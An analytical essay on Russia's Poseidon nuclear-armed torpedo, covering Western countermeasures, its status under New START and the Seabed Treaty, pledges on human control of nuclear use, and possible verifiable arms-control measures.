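In August 2026 the US Navy was seeking prototypes for Silent Anvil, an air-launched torpedo system that it calls a "standoff delivery system" for anti-submarine warfare (Harper 2026, *Navy seeks to prototype air-launched torpedo system for Silent Anvil program*). The weapon will glide to its target area, and the Navy wants companies to explore two designs (Peck 2026, *US Navy’s new anti-submarine torpedo will be a glide weapon*). An aircraft could therefore put a torpedo in Poseidon's path from further away, but the torpedo would still have to be fast enough and dive deep enough to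 intercept Poseidon.

Britain is experimenting with launching weapons from uncrewed submarines. In September 2026 the Royal Navy fired a Mk 48 from one called Excalibur (Barrett, 2026, *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*). A month later it was asking companies about a large uncrewed submarine, the Type 93 (Shephard, *All eyes on Royal Navy’s Type 93 market engagement*). Such a vessel might wait for weeks across a likely route, in the forward position a Mk 48 would need, but a handful of them could cover only a tiny part of the Atlantic. Silent Anvil and the British vessels would make it easier to position a weapon, but they would not provide a ready interceptor.

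### Does Poseidon need a response?

The case for doing little starts from Mattis's argument. Two submarines could carry 12 Poseidons between them, while Russia has about 1,500 warheads on its missiles. A perfect defence against Poseidon would therefore stop less than 1% of the combined total. Submarines sent to follow Poseidon's carriers would also be unavailable to protect undersea cables or missile submarines. Kroenig and colleagues add that if Putin wants to frighten the West, a strong reaction would help him, and that the United States might prefer to let Russia waste money on a weapon that changes nothing. But they also see a risk that, if ignored, he would build something more dangerous to get attention.

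The opposing case has become stronger since Trump ordered Golden Dome. In 2018 the United States accepted that Russia could retaliate with missiles, so it made sense to accept retaliation by torpedo too. A government that is trying to stop Russian missiles cannot consistently dismiss Poseidon on the grounds that the missiles will get through anyway. If the shield ever worked, Russia would have a reason to move more of its warheads under water. But such a shield is a long way off, so the United States can wait before paying for a special interceptor.

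Better surveillance and submarine hunting are easier to justify now because they would also help against ordinary submarines and cable sabotage. Kroenig and colleagues recommended in 2020 that Washington explore every way of threatening the torpedo and make Russia's motives an intelligence priority. The right response depends on those motives, since a weapon built to create jobs calls for a different answer from one meant for use in war.

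Countermeasures might also help in negotiations. If NATO could reliably follow the carrier submarines, Poseidon would be less valuable to Russia, which might then ask for less in return for giving it up. The effect would probably be small, because Starchak expects Moscow to demand concessions on missile defence and precision weapons, and a better torpedo would not change those demands.

Kroenig and his co-authors expect that if a Poseidon turned up near a harbour during a crisis, allied governments would argue over whether attacking it would be an act of war. The allies could settle much of that argument beforehand without buying anything.

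## Can arms control cover weapons like this?

A treaty could cover Poseidon if Russia agreed to one. The submarines that carry it are few and enormous, so a limit on them would be fairly easy to check. But New START did not apply to Poseidon and has since expired, and Russia wants more in exchange for limits than the United States is likely to give.

### Why New START did not count it

Article II of New START limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. Poseidon is also launched from a submarine, but it fell outside these limits because it is a torpedo, and a ballistic missile must follow a ballistic path for most of its flight.

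The New START negotiators listed the categories of "strategic offensive arms" they meant, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the American government prepared for the Senate. They did not write a general definition, which might have included any long-range nuclear weapon. A new missile or bomber that fitted one of the categories was a "new type" and counted automatically, as Sarmat would have. A long-range weapon that fitted none of them was a "new kind". Article V gave each country the right to raise such a weapon in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides discussed how the treaty was working.

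This right was weak, and the American analysis describes the paragraph as included "only for emphasis" because either country could already put any concern on the commission's agenda. The United States also wanted freedom for its own future weapons. Its negotiators said they would not count long-range conventional systems as new kinds of strategic arms. If Russia objected to one, the United States would have to try to resolve the matter in the commission but could deploy the weapon in the meantime. Russia could have made the same argument for a Poseidon with a conventional warhead, which Putin says is possible.

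American and Russian officials disagreed about what Article V could achieve. In May 2019 Andrea Thompson, a senior State Department official, said that technical experts from the two countries had begun discussing Russia's new weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). John Sullivan, then deputy secretary of state, argued that extending the treaty without including them would constrain the United States while Russia expanded its forces outside the limits. In November 2019 Vladimir Leontyev of the Russian foreign ministry said that including Poseidon would require amending the treaty, and that Moscow would then have its own list of American weapons to discuss, according to Reif and Bugos's *Moscow Sends Warning on New START* (2019). Earlier that year Anatoly Antonov, Russia's ambassador in Washington, had said that the new weapons were "not a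 subject matter of the treaty", though Russia would discuss them in separate talks on strategic stability, TASS reported.

Russia had the stronger legal argument. The commission could make technical changes by itself, but it could not change each country's substantive rights and obligations, and adding a category of weapon would have changed both. The disagreement made little practical difference, because Russia would have had to consent either way.

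In 2019, Melamed and Rusten thought Poseidon "ripe for discussion" under Article V, but expected it to enter service in 2027 or later, after the latest date the treaty could expire. They valued the commission mainly because both countries had already agreed to discuss such weapons there. The commission last met in October 2021, and in early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

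Counting Poseidon under New START would hardly have reduced Russia's forces. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the treaty's limit. Adding 12 Poseidons would have required Russia to remove 11 warheads from missiles or bombers, less than 1% of the total. The United States would have benefited more from the information about Poseidon than from this reduction, because the treaty required each country to declare where its weapons were and admit inspectors.

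### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did nothing to upset the existing balance. Washington had not replied by late December, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Russia says to respond in kind if US conducts nuclear tests* (2025). TASS's *Russia ready to extend New START limits beyond one year* reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov had meanwhile said Russia might keep the limits for longer than a year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement.

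Accounts of the American answer differ. Trump "did not respond", according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026), but Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned the offer down. Both may be right, since the administration could have left the offer unanswered while making clear publicly that it wanted something else. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Washington was not interested and wanted a "better" agreement that included China.

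The offer would not have limited Poseidon anyway, because the limits Putin proposed to keep did not cover it. Starchak thought the plan would preserve Russia's advantage in new weapons for another year while stopping the United States from enlarging its arsenal. That overstates the benefit to Russia, which would also have had to keep its missile warheads at the old level.

Little has happened since. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Ryabkov said in June 2026 that Moscow had noticed American signals about discussing some aspects of strategic stability, but that a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia. On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said a new treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible, the state agency RIA Novosti reported.

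Three days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. In their published statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but did not mention Poseidon, new kinds of weapons or a successor to New START. The leaders gave no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear arms control talks with the United States, with or without China, Kommersant reported. In December Kimball wrote that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format.

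Kimball wants the five oldest nuclear powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, "especially long-range missiles and bombers", as a first step. Such a freeze might not stop Poseidon, depending on its terms. If it used New START's categories, Russia could keep building the submarines that carry Poseidon without violating the freeze.

### What Russia wants in return

Russia has said for years that it will discuss limits on Poseidon only alongside the American weapons it says made Poseidon necessary. Antonov told a Washington conference in March 2019 that a treaty covering the new Russian systems would also have to cover missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. According to Starchak, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov took the same position before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, naming missile defence and American plans for conventional strikes anywhere in the world within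 an hour.

Russia's demand that arms control cover missile defences is not unreasonable in principle. The United States accepted in New START's preamble that offensive and defensive arms are connected and that the connection would matter more as arsenals shrank. But Russia accepted in the same preamble that the defences in place in 2010 did not undermine its deterrent, and the United States has added only a few long-range interceptors since.

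Starchak thinks an agreement is unlikely because he sees no sign that Washington would compromise on either missile defence or precision weapons. The exchange would also be very uneven. Russia would give up perhaps 30 torpedoes not yet in service, while the United States would have to restrict either Golden Dome or conventional missiles that it would use in almost any war. Starchak adds that giving up so few weapons would save Russia little money, so the financial incentive that encouraged earlier agreements is largely missing.

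Russia has softened its conditions before. In March 2019 Antonov said that Russia would not discuss extending New START until the United States dealt with Russian complaints about how American launchers had been converted. By the end of that year Putin had offered to extend the treaty without conditions, and the two countries extended it in February 2021. But Russia liked the treaty and gave up nothing by extending it, whereas abandoning Poseidon would mean writing off submarines it has spent more than a decade building. The precedent is therefore more encouraging for small steps that leave the weapon in place.

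### Tests without notice

In June 2023 Ryabkov said Russia would not notify the United States of Poseidon tests. According to TASS's *Russia will not notify US of Poseidon drone tests*, he explained that agreements from the 1980s require notice of ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises, and that neither requirement applies to Poseidon. No treaty or verification mechanism covers weapons of this kind, as Cyprus Mail's *Russia won't tell US number of nuclear warheads in Belarus* (2023) also noted.

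Ryabkov was right about the missile agreements. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of a long-range ballistic missile test. After Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep giving this notice, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023), an Associated Press report. Its officials evidently see some benefit in making sure a test isn't mistaken for an attack, even when relations are very bad.

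A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union may also apply to some Poseidon tests. It requires each side to warn sailors, usually three to five days ahead, of any activity on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft. A 24-metre torpedo running at high speed through a fishing area would seem to qualify. But the warning would not have to name the weapon, so the Pentagon might not learn what was being tested. The agreement also may not cover tests in the White Sea, where Russia has tested much of its naval equipment, because Russia treats it as internal waters.

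### Skif and the Seabed Treaty

Skif, the reported seabed version of Poseidon, is the only version that an existing treaty clearly restricts. Russia and the United States are both parties to the Seabed Treaty, which opened for signature in February 1971 and entered into force in May 1972. Under Article I, states may not "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons on or beneath the ocean floor, nor structures, launching installations or other facilities specifically designed to store, test or use them.

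The ban applies more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Inside that distance, a state may place nuclear weapons off its own coast, but it needs another country's consent to place them off that country's coast. Russia could therefore legally lay a Skif ten miles from Murmansk, but not in the middle of the Barents Sea, off Norway or off New York. This rules out most of the places where a Skif would be hard to find, but still allows Russia to lay one in its own coastal waters, where it would be easiest to guard.

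A Skif container beyond the 12-mile line would break the treaty even while empty, because it would be a launching installation designed for a nuclear weapon. It would still break the treaty if it could also launch a conventional torpedo. When the United States ratified the treaty, its officials explained that a facility designed for nuclear weapons was forbidden even if it could also use other weapons.

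The treaty is less clear about a Poseidon lying on the seabed without a container. The American officials also said that a submarine would not break the treaty by anchoring or resting on the seabed, because it is a vessel that can navigate in the water above. Russia could argue the same about Poseidon. The opposing argument seems stronger under Article I. Poseidon is itself a nuclear weapon rather than a ship that carries them, and leaving one on the seabed to wait for a signal is very close to laying a nuclear mine, which the treaty forbids. No court or conference has decided the question. The treaty would not apply if Poseidon kept moving or floated above the bottom.

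Compliance with the treaty is hard to check. Any party may observe what others do on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast, provided it does not interfere. If it still has doubts, it can ask for consultations, which may lead to an agreed inspection. It can also take a serious case to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A party may withdraw from the treaty with three months' notice. The most useful step would be for the United States to photograph the container with an underwater vehicle and publish the pictures, which it could do without the Security Council.

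### Promises to keep people in control

Several governments have promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Britain promised the same year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times". The two countries and France then jointly committed to human control over the actions needed to inform and carry out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

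Russia has not joined any of these statements and is not known to have published one of its own. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, many governments endorsed human control over actions "concerning nuclear weapons employment", but the document was not binding and China did not sign, according to Fortune (2024). GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Neither the United States nor China joined the declaration at the next summit in the series, in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

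In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Russia and the United States both voted against it. The United States did so even though its own policy already required human control, so Russia's vote is poor evidence that it wants to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Russia has at least been willing to talk about the subject. A week before the Shenzhen summit, American, Russian and Chinese officials were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. The declaration the leaders signed does not mention AI. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were a good thing, Reuters reported.

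Russia could sign all of these pledges and still deploy Poseidon unchanged, because people would still order its launch. The American wording comes closest to covering what happens after launch, because it includes decisions to end nuclear use, and a president who wanted to end it would need some way to stop weapons already travelling. But neither the United States nor Britain can recall a ballistic missile, so neither can have meant its pledge to require that ability.

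The UN talks on autonomous weapons have a different gap. Government experts meeting in Geneva under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons have a mandate to prepare the elements of an agreement for a conference in November 2026. Their working description covers weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. A Poseidon sent to a port at coordinates people had entered in advance would not fit that description, though one that searched for an aircraft carrier might. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient, and the experts decide by consensus, so Russia can block a result. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 supported.

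Two older commitments that Russia has accepted are more relevant to a torpedo already at sea:

| Commitment | Russia's position | Would it cover a Poseidon after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French pledges, 2022 | Not a party | No, because people had already decided to launch |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Not involved | No, for the same reason |
| Seoul document, 2024 | Not invited | No, for the same reason |
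| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Voted against | No, because it concerns command systems |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Takes part but opposes a new treaty | Only if Poseidon selected its own target |
| Five-power statement on preventing nuclear war, 2022 | Joined | Partly, because it includes preventing unintended use |
| US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Bound by it | Yes, after an accident or an unauthorised launch |

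In the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (The White House, 2022), Russia and the four other long-established nuclear powers said they would strengthen their measures against unauthorised or unintended use. A Poseidon explosion after a ceasefire would be unintended in the ordinary sense, but the statement is not legally binding and does not mention recalling weapons after launch.

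The 1971 agreement is binding and much more specific. If an accident or unauthorised act might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war, the country that owns the weapon must notify the other country immediately and make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. This would cover a Poseidon that escaped during an exercise, but not clearly one that Russia launched deliberately and then regretted launching. A country can also make every effort to stop a weapon and still fail because it has no radio link to it.

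### What could governments agree and check?

| Measure | How others could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nuclear-armed, reactor-driven underwater vehicles | Satellites, inspections of submarines and stores, proof that launchers have been removed | Russia would want a very high price |
| Limit on launch tubes | A display of each submarine's tubes, then satellites and inspections | Says little about spare vehicles |
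| Advance notice of tests | Hydrophones, patrol aircraft and tracking of support ships | Does not limit the weapon |
| No nuclear weapons on the seabed, including near home | Tracking of laying ships; underwater search beyond 12 miles | Very hard to check in Russian waters |
| Declared recall or disabling function | A demonstration on one test vehicle | Nobody can confirm that deployed vehicles have it |

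A ban would be the easiest limit to enforce once it existed, because a single sighting of a Poseidon would prove a violation. Under a numerical limit, inspectors would have to determine whether Russia had more than it was allowed. The United States has no such weapon, so it would give up nothing now. Melamed and Rusten raised the possibility of a ban because of the radiation risks, and in 2020 the American arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, urged Russia to shelve both Poseidon and Burevestnik, according to Asia Times. He offered Moscow nothing in return. A ban would also have to specify a nuclear warhead or a reactor, because a rule based on size alone would cover large uncrewed submarines that Western navies want for conventional tasks.

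Counting launch tubes would fit most easily into a successor to New START. That treaty counted a submarine's missile launchers from the day the submarine left the shipyard's building hall or slipway and entered the water. Under the same rule, *Khabarovsk*'s reported six tubes would have counted from 1 November 2025. Adding *Belgorod*'s would bring the current total to 12. Satellites can count the submarines but not the tubes, which are inside the hull. New START also required each country to exhibit new types of weapon so that the other could confirm their technical characteristics. Under a similar rule, Russia could show each submarine once, and the United States could then use satellites to watch for a refit.

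Inspectors would have trouble telling whether a Poseidon carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Under New START, they could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object on a missile was not nuclear. Poseidon contains a reactor, so a detector would probably pick up radiation whichever warhead it carried. The simplest solution would be to count every Poseidon as nuclear-armed. New START did something similar by counting conventional warheads on ballistic missiles towards its limit of 1,550 warheads.

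A limit on tubes would not cover spare torpedoes, which Russia could release from a surface ship or put in a Skif container. New START did not limit the number of spare missiles either, but it required each country to keep them at declared sites, so a missile found anywhere else was a violation. A new treaty could apply that rule to Poseidon and allow launchers only on declared submarines.

Such a treaty could also extend the seabed ban to coastal waters. The first START treaty, signed in 1991, forbade launchers for ballistic and cruise missiles on the ocean floor and on the beds of rivers and lakes. New START omitted this rule, and a new version of it would have to cover torpedoes too. Outsiders could not easily inspect the bottom of a Russian fjord, but they could track the few ships able to lay and recover a container that large.

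Governments could agree on test notification sooner than on any other measure. It would leave Poseidon in service and would not require Washington to change its missile defences. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) notes that the United States and Russia already have a channel for exchanging arms control notifications. The study favours political commitments of this kind, which need no ratification, as a near-term step. Russia could give 24 hours' notice of each test's date and area, as it does for missiles. Moscow would lose some of the benefit of keeping American forces uncertain, and it might ask for notice of American interceptor tests in return. Western navies would notice many violations, because tests involve support ships and Poseidon is loud at high speed.

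A declared recall function, which would let Russia stop a Poseidon after launch, would address the weapon's particular danger most directly, but it is almost impossible to verify. Russia could let foreign observers listen while a test vehicle received a recall order and stopped. This would show that the function can work, but not that Russia had installed it in the other vehicles or would leave it switched on. No government would let a rival examine the software and codes of a nuclear weapon. In January 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, although nobody could check this and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. A recall declaration would be a similar gesture, with the added risk that leaders might rely on it in a war.

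A promise to give warning would be more useful. Russia and the United States could extend the 1971 accident agreement to any nuclear weapon still travelling when a ceasefire begins, and require its owner to disclose the target, route and expected time of arrival. This would work even if Poseidon had no receiver. Nobody could verify the promise in peacetime, but in a war the US Navy could soon test the information by searching along the route Moscow gave.
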